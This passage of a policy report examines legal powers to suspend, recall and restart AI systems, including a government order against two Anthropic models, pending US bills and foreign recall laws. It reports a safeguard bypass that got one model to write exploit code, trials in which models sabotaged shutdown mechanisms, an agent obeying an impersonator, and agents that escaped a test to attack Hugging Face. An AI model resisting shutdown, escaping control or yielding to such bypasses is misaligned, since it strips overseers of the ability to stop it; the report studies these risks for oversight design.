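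A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times on a new finding. The developer can apply to have an order lifted, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days.

At the hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order and give the developer all the information it is based on. However, the Secretary also decides the outcome and may choose a hearing officer to conduct the hearing. The developer can normally go before an independent judge only after a final order, because the bill largely bars courts from reviewing provisional ones.

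Congress does not vote on emergency orders. The commerce and judiciary committees of both houses receive each order with the reasons for it, and are notified within seven days of its end. The Secretary has to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, but not provisional orders, so the public might not learn the official reasons for a six-week suspension. The changes that Lau and colleagues describe in Representative Trahan's rewrite do not concern the emergency powers.

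### Anthropic's draft

Under Anthropic's draft bill, only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and it would first have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. Politico reported in October 2026 that the company had been showing the draft to members of Congress, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

Anthropic's draft uses the same thresholds of harm as the FRONTIER Act but covers fewer causes. According to Baker Botts's summary, the harm must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act's list includes chemical weapons, so a model that helped terrorists make nerve gas would fall under the Act but apparently not under the draft.

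Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Its list of dangers is weaker, and it leaves the model online while the judge considers the request. That delay can be short, because federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side, and the order can last up to 14 days. If the draft left that power in place, the two bills would differ less in speed than in whom the government has to persuade.

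A judge has an advantage over a Cabinet member in having no quarrel with the company and no election to win. But the judge would have to assess technical and perhaps classified evidence in an afternoon, possibly after hearing only from the department's experts. Anthropic has an interest in the question because it lost its two most capable models, four months before the report, to an order that no judge had approved.

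### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company as saying that Anthropic had told the government about the date several times and heard no objection. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning. Officials reportedly also worried about unauthorised Chinese access (Nolan, 2026).

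The two sides disagree about the hours that followed. An official told Axios that the administration spent much of Friday morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. In Politico's account, relayed by Digital Today, officials asked the company to take both models down voluntarily within 24 hours, and it refused. An Anthropic source said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes and would not describe the threat. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable 5.

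The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic withdrew both models for all users, but its older models stayed available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. It also warns businesses to look for tools that might switch to the newest model automatically.

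Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. It cites two provisions, although Perez describes the order's legal basis as unstated. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines both. One concerns military-intelligence uses by buyers from certain countries, including China and Russia. The letter applied it to foreigners of every nationality and did not explain what military use the models made possible. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Just Security notes that the Commerce Department had regularly sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

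A chip leaves the country when a company ships it abroad, but a Fable 5 user receives only answers to questions, not the model's weights or code. The department's own rules treat cloud computing as a service outside export controls. The department could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by training on many of its answers. The Harvard article argues that this is unconvincing, because the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the country exempt compiled programs, even though a skilled engineer can reverse-engineer those too. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

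### What the evidence showed

Anthropic said that officials had described their evidence to it only verbally. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that Amazon's researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. Every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

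Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions network defenders normally ask. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi says the supposed bypass amounted to the request "fix this code". He still thinks that the White House needs the power to take such a model offline in an emergency, and that Anthropic should have withdrawn Fable 5 when officials asked.

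The government has defended the order without giving details. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also said other departments had not formally reviewed the order and did not need to. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) quotes officials complaining that Anthropic had failed to honour the June executive order, although that order only set up a voluntary process. Another source told Axios that the government would not have acted if Anthropic had paused access or fixed the problem instead of dismissing it.

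Anthropic's comparison is the best public evidence, and it suggests that the bypass gave attackers little that they couldn't get elsewhere. But Anthropic chose and ran the tests, had a strong interest in the result, and tested only what Amazon had already found. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Officials who had just heard that one safeguard had failed could reasonably ask what other attacks might succeed. That concern would justify a stop of a few days for testing, but it does not easily justify 19 days without a published reason, particularly as Anthropic says that the government's testers later judged even the original safeguards extraordinarily strong.

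### The staged return

Mythos 5, the more dangerous version, returned before Fable 5, but only for a few users. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that safeguards were good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use it (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The Decoder reports that Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations.

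Anthropic's new filter blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. It also rejects more harmless programming requests than before, so customers got back a somewhat less useful product. The company promised the government earlier access to some future models, quick warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. Bove (2026) calls the settlement a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

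Anthropic presents these promises as partly a continuation of earlier work, and some may be useful, but they go well beyond fixing one bypass. A company that doesn't know what would end an order has a reason to offer whatever might please the officials who issued it. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process, which leaves them much less free to decline it.

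### What the bills would have changed

Under the FRONTIER Act, Lutnick would have had to determine, at least provisionally, that Fable 5 or Mythos 5 presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Because help with a cyber weapon counts only if it is not publicly available, Anthropic would have argued that rival models gave the same help. It is unclear from the text whether that argument would have succeeded, because a separate exclusion for public information does not cover information that people can get only from other AI models. This suggests the sponsors did not want the availability of one risky model to excuse another.

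The Act would have improved the procedure more than the speed. Anthropic would have received the reasons for the order, the conditions for lifting it and, at a hearing, the information behind it. Congress would have received a copy by 15 June. The Secretary could have restricted only the hacking functions, without the nationality rule that forced Anthropic to shut out everyone. But a provisional order could have lasted until 27 July, 26 days after Fable 5 returned.

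The clause that makes section 8 the only route is meant to prevent another improvised order. It would make an export-control order unenforceable if an imminent catastrophic risk were a substantial part of the reason for it. But Gizmodo reports that Lutnick's letter did not mention cybersecurity. An administration that wanted to avoid section 8 could send the same letter again, and Anthropic would have to prove the real reason in court. Congress could close this gap by applying section 8 to any federal order that effectively withdraws a frontier model from the American public, whatever reason officials give. Export controls that kept a model from particular foreign buyers would be unaffected.

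Under Anthropic's draft, government lawyers would have had to take Amazon's report to a judge on 12 June. On the evidence that has since become public, they would probably have lost. If the researchers had instead found a way to unlock all of Fable 5's hacking abilities, the government would have had a much better case, but the model would have stayed online until the judge ruled.

The shutdown power in the AI Kill Switch Act might not have applied to Fable 5. According to Broadband Breakfast, the Act covers a system offered to others only if the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Fable 5 was three days old, so unless "system" includes the older Claude models, the Act would have given the Homeland Security Department no power over it. The same would be true of every new model in its first months, when officials know least about it. Reportable incidents must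 also happen outside structured testing, which may exclude a flaw that researchers find by looking for it.

### The drilling moratorium of 2010

American judges have ruled on a comparable order against the oil industry. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and caused a huge oil spill. On 28 May Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling, which stopped work at 33 wells. Hornbeck Offshore Services, whose ships supplied the rigs, sued along with several other companies.

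Judge Martin Feldman blocked the moratorium on 22 June, 25 days after it began. He found that the department had probably acted arbitrarily, because it had not explained why one rig's failure meant all the others were in immediate danger. The department's report had also implied that a group of engineers supported the six-month halt, when several of them said they did not.

Salazar withdrew the order on 12 July and issued a new one the same day, with more evidence and a different legal justification. Feldman later held the department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed him in 2012 because his injunction had not forbidden a new order. Salazar ended the second moratorium in October 2010, but the department did not approve a new well of the kind it had stopped until the end of February 2011. An agency that also issues the ordinary permits can continue a halt after the emergency order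 ends.

Section 8 would avoid Feldman's main objection, because each order must identify a developer and its models and explain the danger they present. It would have let the Secretary suspend the OpenAI models involved after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, but suspending every other company's agents would have required a separate determination about each company. This protects firms that have done nothing wrong, but it would slow the government down if all the leading models shared a flaw.

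The Act would also make it harder to correct a weak first order. Under section 8, a second provisional order requires materially different facts, and new evidence about the same danger may not qualify. Salazar's second moratorium, which addressed the same danger as his first with better evidence, might have failed this test. Congress could allow one corrected order but subtract the days already used from the 45-day limit.

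Hornbeck owned supply ships rather than rigs, and Legion Legaltech sued over models it had not made, but only the developer can ask for a hearing under section 8. A developer that needs the government's goodwill for its next release may prefer to settle quietly, leaving its customers with nobody to argue their case. The law could let a few substantially affected customers submit evidence at the developer's hearing without giving each a separate one.

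### When the government wants to deploy faster

In the opposite kind of emergency, a government wants to use a system before the usual checks are complete. If a foreign attack were shutting down hospital networks, the intelligence agency might ask to run a new version of its cyber agent before testing was finished. American law allows similar early use of medicines, weapons and the government's own AI.

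A 2004 law lets the Food and Drug Administration authorise an unapproved medicine for emergency use once the health secretary has declared that an emergency justifies it. The agency must reasonably believe the medicine may be effective and that its likely benefits outweigh its risks, and there must be no adequate approved alternative. Ordinary approval requires substantial evidence that the medicine works. Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine received emergency authorisation in December 2020 and full approval in August 2021. The agency authorised hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, for some COVID-19 patients in March 2020 and revoked the authorisation 79 days later because it no longer believed the drug was likely to work.

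Until 2013, these authorisations ended when the health secretary's declaration lapsed, which happened after a year unless the secretary renewed it. Congress then removed the limit, so an authorisation now lasts until the secretary ends the declaration or the agency revokes the authorisation. The COVID-19 public health emergency ended in May 2023, but emergency authorisations could continue because they depended on a separate declaration.

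The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons lets the Deputy Secretary of Defense waive the senior reviews, but not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need. It sets no end date for the waiver, so forces could keep a weapon long after the urgent need has passed. Senator Slotkin's bill would require notice to Congress within days of a waiver for autonomous lethal force, but that notice would not end the waiver.

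For civilian agencies, White House rules from April 2025 require safeguards such as testing before use and continued monitoring for "high-impact" AI, which mainly means AI that affects people's rights or safety. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard for a particular system after finding in writing that the safeguard would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must track waivers and can revoke them, but they have no fixed expiry date. The officer works for the agency that wants the system, as does the official who would have to acknowledge that the waiver is no longer needed.

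Temporary permission also becomes permanent because people come to rely on what it allows. The Pentagon sent the Predator drone to the Balkans in 1995 as a demonstration, before the drone had completed the usual tests. In 2001 the Pentagon's test office judged it neither effective nor suitable for operations. By then commanders depended on it, and the Air Force kept it until 2018. People flew the Predator by remote control, but an agency could become just as dependent on an autonomous AI agent that had replaced its analysts.

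Emergency use can prevent the collection of evidence needed for ordinary approval. Once COVID-19 vaccines became available, the companies offered them to trial volunteers who had received a placebo. This was fair to the volunteers, but it ended much of the long-term comparison between vaccinated and unvaccinated people. If the agency put its new agent on every hospital network at once, it would have no similar network without the agent for comparison.

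Section 8's time limits could work in reverse here, so that a slow review would stop the agent. The agency could run the untested agent for up to 45 days, and could not get a second emergency permission on the same facts. It would notify the oversight committee within 48 hours and start the ordinary tests by day 10, while human staff continued to defend a few comparable networks without the agent. On day 45 the agent's credentials would expire unless the agency had obtained an ordinary authorisation. This would give the agency a strong reason to finish its tests, but it could also leave hospitals exposed in the middle of an attack. The committee should therefore be able to grant one short extension for the networks under attack, but not for any new ones.

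## Recalling a system that is already running

When an authorisation expires or an official issues an emergency order, somebody has to take the system out of service. The manufacturer of a dangerous toaster can ask customers to send it back, but the company that built an AI model may control only some of the computers that run it. An agent may also have started work elsewhere that continues after the model stops.

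### What recall means for software

The EU AI Act defines recall as any measure that aims to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use, as Perez notes. For software, that leaves four main options:

- block access, either for everyone or for particular accounts;
- disable a function, such as running code or making payments;
- replace the model with a repaired or older version;
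- delete the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

Deletion is the hardest recall measure to verify. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo company, to delete face-recognition models it had trained on customers' pictures without proper consent. The commission had to rely on the company's sworn statement that it had deleted them. Outsiders can't easily check such a statement, because anyone with access can copy weights quickly, and further training can make a copy hard to recognise. Deletion also destroys evidence and rules out repairing the system, so it makes sense only once the investigation is over.

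A company that runs the model on its own servers can use any of the four options quickly. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 within five hours of the government's letter. If the model runs on customers' machines, the company can reach it only if the software checks for updates or needs a valid licence. An intelligence agency that runs its copy on a closed network keeps the old version until somebody replaces it on site.

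Openly published weights cannot be recalled, but the company can take down its download page, and officials can press the websites that distribute the model and the cloud companies that run it for others. Since 2014, European courts have similarly required Google to remove some links from searches for a person's name, even when the original page is lawful and stays online. But none of the AI laws and standards that Perez surveyed is addressed to the websites that distribute models.

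### Where a running agent can be halted

Suppose a hospital group uses an agent to buy supplies. The agent's program runs on a rented cloud server, sends questions to a model on the model company's servers, and turns the answers into emails, orders and payments. Then the agent starts paying forged invoices. Perez identifies six places where somebody could halt such an agent.

| Place | Who usually controls it | What a halt there does | What can continue |
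|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model company | The agent gets no new instructions | The program carries out the instructions it already has |
| Access to tools and services | Hospital group | The agent loses the payment account | The program may try another account or route |
| The program's server | Hospital group or cloud operator | The program stops | The program can start again on another server |
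| The model's servers | Model company | The model stops answering requests | The program keeps running, with some requests already sent |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | The model has nothing to run on | Export controls cover buying chips, not using them |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | The equipment goes off | Payments already made stand, and logs may be damaged |

None of these steps gets any money back. If the agent made 30 payments before anyone noticed, the hospital group has to ask its bank to reverse them. It also has to cancel any false orders and write to every supplier that received a misleading email.

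The hospital group should probably begin by revoking the program's login to the payment account, which it can do without asking the model company. The model only produces text, and the program, which is ordinary software, turns that text into actions. Without the login, the program can't make payments, whatever the model produces. The hospital group should then save the program's list of pending tasks and shut the program down. If the fault lies in the model, the model company has to act as well, because other customers' agents may also be paying forged invoices.

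Perez found no law that sets the order of these steps or obliges the firms behind an agent to help each other stop it. When the Conficker worm spread from late 2008, antivirus companies, domain registries and service providers worked together voluntarily to contain it. One participant recalled that the group could not force anyone to do anything, because people would have quit.

An agent may also work around a halt. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, and some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. Most models became more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. The trials used models from 2025 in artificial situations. In a benchmark of ordinary, harmless tasks, also cited by Perez, misbehaviour to avoid shutdown appeared in only about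 16% of cases, which is still too often to rely on the agent's cooperation.

Some agents obey too easily. One obeyed a stranger because he had changed his display name to match the owner's. It shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights. A stop command should therefore go to controls outside the agent, and those controls should verify who sent it.

OpenAI's July test revealed a seventh place to intervene, the shared store of software components through which the agents communicated. They were supposed to read the store but not change it. Closing it would have cut that channel for all of them, whereas stopping one agent would have left hundreds of others in contact.

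### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, to find out what has stopped AI systems in practice. He had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify 1,400 incidents. He wrote the instructions and the rules for settling disagreements in advance. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

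Nobody stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 cases, or about 80%. In the other 241, companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, government agencies ordered a stop in 58 and courts ordered one in 41. Platforms or cloud providers cut off the system in 34 cases, and an automatic cut-off inside the system stopped it in the remaining 32.

Perez then asked what could have stopped the system in each of the 972 cases. In 340 cases, somebody had a usable way to stop it and didn't use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but something it required was missing. That was usually legal authority, but for autonomous systems, which Perez calls agentic, it was usually the technology.

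| Type of system | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| Produces an output for a person to use | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a person's decision | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 5 | 30 |
| Total | 506 | 126 |

The agentic row is the most relevant to autonomous systems, but it contains only 35 incidents. Of the 30 with missing technology, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and only six involved software agents. Six is too few to show what agents like the hospital group's usually lack. A self-driving car that fails to see a lorry needs better sensors, whereas the hospital group could cut off its agent with ordinary login controls if somebody had set them up.

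The large figure for missing authority also depends on how Perez classified harms from deepfakes and similar content on platforms. He counted them as a lack of legal authority, although he acknowledges that reliably screening such content beforehand isn't technically feasible. Someone who gave more weight to that limit would move many of these cases into the other category.

The 80% figure comes from a database of things that went wrong, which probably misses many systems that somebody stopped quietly before they did any damage. The classification also excludes withdrawals made after the harm is complete, a rule that is hard to apply consistently. It counts Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after a car killed a pedestrian in 2018 as a stop, but not a shopping mall's withdrawal of its security robots days after one collided with a small child.

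The two models gave the same answer in about 80% of incidents when asked what had stopped a system, but in only about 60% when asked whether a stop had been feasible. Perez also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had matched, and changed the answer in five. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the main result is more secure, because even if they were far off, most of these incidents would still be ones in which the system was not stopped.

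### Recall powers in Europe, Vietnam and Korea

Perez found seven laws with binding stop duties among his forty instruments. Only three deal with an AI system in operation: the EU AI Act, Vietnam's AI law and an older Korean law on digital services. The other four deal with services or their use. Chinese regulators, for example, can order a company to suspend a chatbot service. In California, a company must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has removed the system's ability to label its output as AI-generated.

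Articles 79 to 83 of the EU AI Act give national authorities several routes to a recall:

- Under Article 79, an authority can order the operator of a risky system that breaks the rules to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the operator doesn't, the authority must act itself.
- Article 80 deals with systems that a provider has wrongly classified as not high-risk.
- Article 81 extends a justified national measure to every member state.
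- Article 82 covers a high-risk system that follows the rules but is still dangerous. The authority must require the operator to remove the danger.
- Article 83 covers formal failures such as missing technical documents. If they persist, the authority can restrict or recall the system.

Perez describes these powers as powers over a system's presence on the market, and says no authority can use the stop button that the Act requires in high-risk systems. Perez is right about the button but understates the powers, since recall includes disabling a system already in use. Speed is a bigger problem, because the deadline is fifteen working days, or three weeks, unless an authority sets a shorter one. Whatever the deadline, nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped.

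The duty to recall a system can also fall on a company that does not control the computers it runs on. A firm that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or puts its own name on it, becomes the legal provider. The company that trained the model then loses that role for the system, even if the model still runs on its servers.

For general-purpose models, Article 93(1)(c) lets the European Commission require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model itself. A provider that refuses can be fined the same amount as for a missed notification, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

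Vietnam's law, passed in 2025 and in force since March 2026, assigns responsibility more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must repair, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. The authorities can also order a suspension or recall without waiting for the company to act. Systems that were already running when the law took effect have 12 months to comply, or 18 in health care, education and finance. During that period, the authorities can stop these systems if they find a risk of serious harm, even without an incident. For newer systems, Perez mentions only the power that follows a serious incident, so the authorities may have to wait longer to stop a new system than an old one.

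Korea's emergency shutdown looks the fastest of the three on paper. Since 2020 the head of any central government agency has been able to require a developer, provider or user to activate it to prevent imminent harm to life or body, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so an agency might order a company to activate one that was never built. And since every central agency has the power, none is clearly responsible for using it. Korea's newer AI law funds research into how to implement the emergency shutdown, which suggests the function is not ready.

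These laws would do little about the intelligence agency's cyber agent. A legislature could keep the right to withdraw its permission at any time, as the Bundestag can with troops, but an official would still have to turn the agent off. If an outside officer controlled the agent's credentials, the law could require that officer to confirm the shutdown to the oversight committee within an hour of revoking them.

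### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), also known as H.R. 9917, would create an American power over running systems. It would require companies to keep the technical ability to do four things:

- stop inference, which means running the model to produce outputs;
- terminate users' access;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use;
- shut the system down.

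The Homeland Security Secretary, acting through the head of the federal cybersecurity agency, could order any of these measures after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The Secretary would first have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order itself, so there would be no government-run switch.

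The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn affected users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. Officials would check compliance by audit, inspection or other means, and the Secretary would report to Congress. The bill is stronger here than the EU Act because it requires proof that the system has stopped and preserves evidence for investigators.

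A covered incident includes unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. It also includes sabotage of a shutdown instruction, concealment from monitoring and loss of control, even if no one is injured. The Secretary could therefore act before anyone is hurt, but not on the basis of predicted harm alone. If tests showed that a model could disable a power grid, the Secretary would have no power to act until an incident occurred outside testing. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, by contrast, depend on imminent risk.

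The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face attack that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast points out that the attack began in a test and involved an unreleased model. Lawyers could argue that the test stopped counting as red-teaming once the agents escaped, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment". But an unreleased model has no customers or revenue, so it would probably miss the same $500 million threshold as Fable 5. Counting the company's total AI revenue and covering internal use would close this gap.

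Three other provisions need repair:

- An order has no expiry date, and the bill sets no conditions for lifting one. The company can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order stays in force, and if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.
- Defying an order could cost $20 million a day. But a violation that results from a "technical defect" doesn't count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, a company whose shutdown mechanism failed on the day of the order could take a month to fix it without penalty.
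- The bill covers systems whose training would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices. If prices halved, a model that now counts as $150 million would count as $75 million and drop out, although it would be no less dangerous. The Secretary has to update the definitions every year and could correct this.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. He also expects companies to meet the official standard and then stop competing on safety. His doubt about speed is reasonable, since three departments would have to confer while the agent kept working. But the company could use the same controls without waiting for an order, so the duty to build them may do more good than the Secretary's power.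 Companies might well settle for the minimum, but that objection is weaker when some now have no reliable way to stop their agents.

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, sponsor the bill. In November Lieu said Congress could still pass it before the session ends, but it was in committee late that month, so he will probably have to reintroduce it. He will then be better placed to promote it, because House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post, starting in January.

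### Returning a system to service

No law that Perez examined specifies who may let a stopped AI system run again, or on what evidence. Aviation regulators have a procedure for this. They ground the aircraft, investigate, require a fix, verify it and allow a conditional return.

The Boeing 737 MAX went through all five stages. One aircraft crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. China grounded the model the next day and Europe's regulator followed on 12 March. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded it on 13 March, before anyone had established the cause, and let aircraft already in the air finish their flights.

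Investigators found that one faulty sensor could make the flight-control software repeatedly push the nose down. Boeing rewrote the software and airlines retrained their pilots. The American regulator lifted the grounding in November 2020, after 20 months, but each aircraft still needed a list of corrections before it could fly. European officials cleared the aircraft two months later, after their own review.

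Regulators grounded the Boeing 787 in January 2013 after two battery failures. Its return depended on proof of a repair rather than a date, and regulators didn't wait for a full explanation. It flew again that April with a modified battery system, including a steel enclosure to contain a fire, although American investigators didn't publish their final report until late 2014. This is a useful precedent for AI because engineers may never learn exactly why a model misbehaved, but they could still limit the damage by taking away its access to payments.

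Cruise, a driverless-taxi company owned by General Motors, never completed the procedure. In October 2023 another car knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise taxi in San Francisco. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over for safety and dragged her about six metres, which made her injuries worse. California suspended the company's driverless permits 22 days after the crash. The state said Cruise had not at first shown it the video of the dragging, which Cruise disputed. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, before its driverless service resumed. A regulator that has to ask the company for evidence may not get all of it, so investigators of AI incidents need direct access to the preserved logs.

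In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars by sending them a software update that added alerts and restrictions to the Autosteer feature. Every car stayed on the road, and the update was much quicker and cheaper than bringing the cars in. But Tesla did not have to prove first that the update worked. In April 2024, after crashes in cars that had received it, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether it was adequate.

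The model company and the program's supplier could repair the fault in the hospital group's purchasing agent. Independent testers would then try forged invoices like those that fooled the agent, along with new kinds, because repairing one weakness can leave similar ones open. The agent could return to service but need a person's approval for any payment over $5,000, and regain its other permissions after two months without a serious error. If officials ordered the halt, the order should name these conditions and the person who certifies that the agent has met them, as Perez recommends.

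### Hospitals, utilities and others who depend on the system

Grounding an aircraft strands its passengers but keeps it from crashing, whereas some other systems become more dangerous when they stop. Operators have to shut down a chemical plant in a set order, because cutting the power abruptly can cause an explosion or a toxic leak. In July 2013 firefighters in Quebec put out a fire on a parked oil train and, following railway instructions, left its engine off. Without the engine, the air brakes lost pressure, and the train later rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic and killed 47 people.

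Replacing a dangerous AI model everywhere in one afternoon could cause failures in many places at once if the replacement had a fault. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike did this in July 2024, when it crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Hospitals postponed operations, airlines cancelled flights, and technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. When a recall allows it, the AI company should therefore send the new version to a few customers first.

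Businesses also worry about losing a model by government order, and TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises this concern about the Kill Switch Act. The U.S. House bill partly addresses it by requiring the Secretary, when writing the rules, to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and milder measures such as slowing a system down, disabling one capability or moving users to a backup or earlier version. But the clause on emergency orders only requires action proportionate to the incident. It doesn't require the Secretary to weigh the harm the order itself might do to hospitals, a duty that could be added in one sentence.

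Staged withdrawal can reduce this harm. Suppose 300 hospitals use an agent to manage medication, and a regulator learns that it occasionally doubles a dose. The withdrawal could take a day:

1. Within minutes, the company disables the agent's power to change doses, while its records and reminders keep working.
2. Within four hours, each hospital gives its pharmacists a list of all pending doses to check.
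3. Within 24 hours, the hospitals move to a backup system or return to paper, and the company shuts the agent down.

A power or water company would need a similar plan, with enough time for engineers to take over the controls. If an agent had already shut down a water plant, restarting the plant might take days even after the agent was stopped, so the company would also need stored water or another supply.

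Staged withdrawal has weaknesses. An earlier version may share the fault, and a backup from another supplier may run on the same model. If 300 hospitals switch to one rival on the same day, the rival may not have enough servers. Staff who have relied on an agent for three years may have forgotten how to work without it. Hospitals could find these problems before a recall by switching the agent off for a few hours twice a year, just as many already switch off their main electricity supply to test their generators.

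A slow withdrawal is the wrong response to an agent that is trying to escape control, because the agent could use the extra hours to copy itself or attack other systems. In that case, officials should revoke its credentials at once and accept the disruption. A law could make staged withdrawal the normal procedure for critical services, but let officials skip stages after writing down why delay would be more dangerous.

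All this takes planning before the system goes into use. Perez proposes an interruption plan that binds every party needed to stop the system. For the medication agent, that means the hospitals, the program's supplier, the cloud operator and the model company. Each hospital would record how long it could manage without the agent and who would take over its work. The regulator would need that information to set the timetable, but would have to store it securely, because an attacker could use it to choose which hospitals to hit first.

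## Constitutional limits on notice, expiry and recall

In the United States, a duty to notify is the easiest of the three devices to defend in court, and a power to stop a system is the hardest. Many of the constitutional risks depend on who makes the decision and by what procedure, so drafters can often reduce them by changing a clause.

### Votes to stop a system

American immigration law once let either house of Congress cancel an official's decision not to deport someone. In 1975 the House used this power against Jagdish Rai Chadha, a former student from Kenya who had overstayed his visa. The Supreme Court ruled seven to two in INS v. Chadha (1983) that the vote had no legal effect, because when Congress changes people's legal rights or duties, both houses must pass the same text and present it to the president to sign or veto. The Court soon applied the rule to vetoes that both houses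 passed without presenting them to the president. That is the main reason to doubt that the June 2026 resolution on Iran bound the president.

Suppose a statute lets the intelligence agency use its cyber agent once it has notified the oversight committees. Congress might limit that permission in any of these ways:

| Limit on the agent's use | Lawful? | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| It ends if an oversight committee objects | No | None, though the agency may choose to comply |
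| It ends if either house votes against it | No | None |
| It ends if both houses vote against it, without the president | No | None |
| It may begin only 30 days after the notice | Yes | Congress has time to ask questions or pass a law |
| It ends if a joint resolution against it becomes law | Yes | The president can veto the resolution |
| It ends on day 180 unless a joint resolution extending it becomes law | Yes | Either house can end the use by not voting |

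The 180-day version gives each house almost the same power as the veto that the Court struck down. It is lawful because the end date is part of the original statute, which went through the full procedure. In 1984, Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, suggested a similar substitute for the veto, with fast-track rules to guarantee a vote. O'Keefe's scheme for approving each high-risk government use by statute has the same structure. He adds that Congress could make an approval void if the agency breaks any of its conditions.

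Justice Byron White objected in his Chadha dissent that, without a legislative veto, Congress would have to write hopelessly detailed laws or hand its power to the executive. His objection applies especially to AI, because nobody can write rules now for everything an agent may do in two years. An expiry date partly addresses the problem by letting Congress grant a broad permission and reconsider it later, but legislators must then find time to vote.

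The ruling also means that if spending on an agent depends on a dated receipt from the committee, a computer should issue the receipt automatically, because a chair who could withhold it would have a veto. A committee could not extend the emergency use of an untested agent while hospitals were under attack, so the statute would have to give that decision to an executive official outside the agency.

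Drafters should also plan for a court striking out the veto. Judges who strike out an unlawful veto usually leave the rest of the statute in force, so the agency would keep its permission without the limit that persuaded legislators to grant it. A clause that ends the permission if a court strikes out the veto can prevent this.

### Limits on the commander in chief

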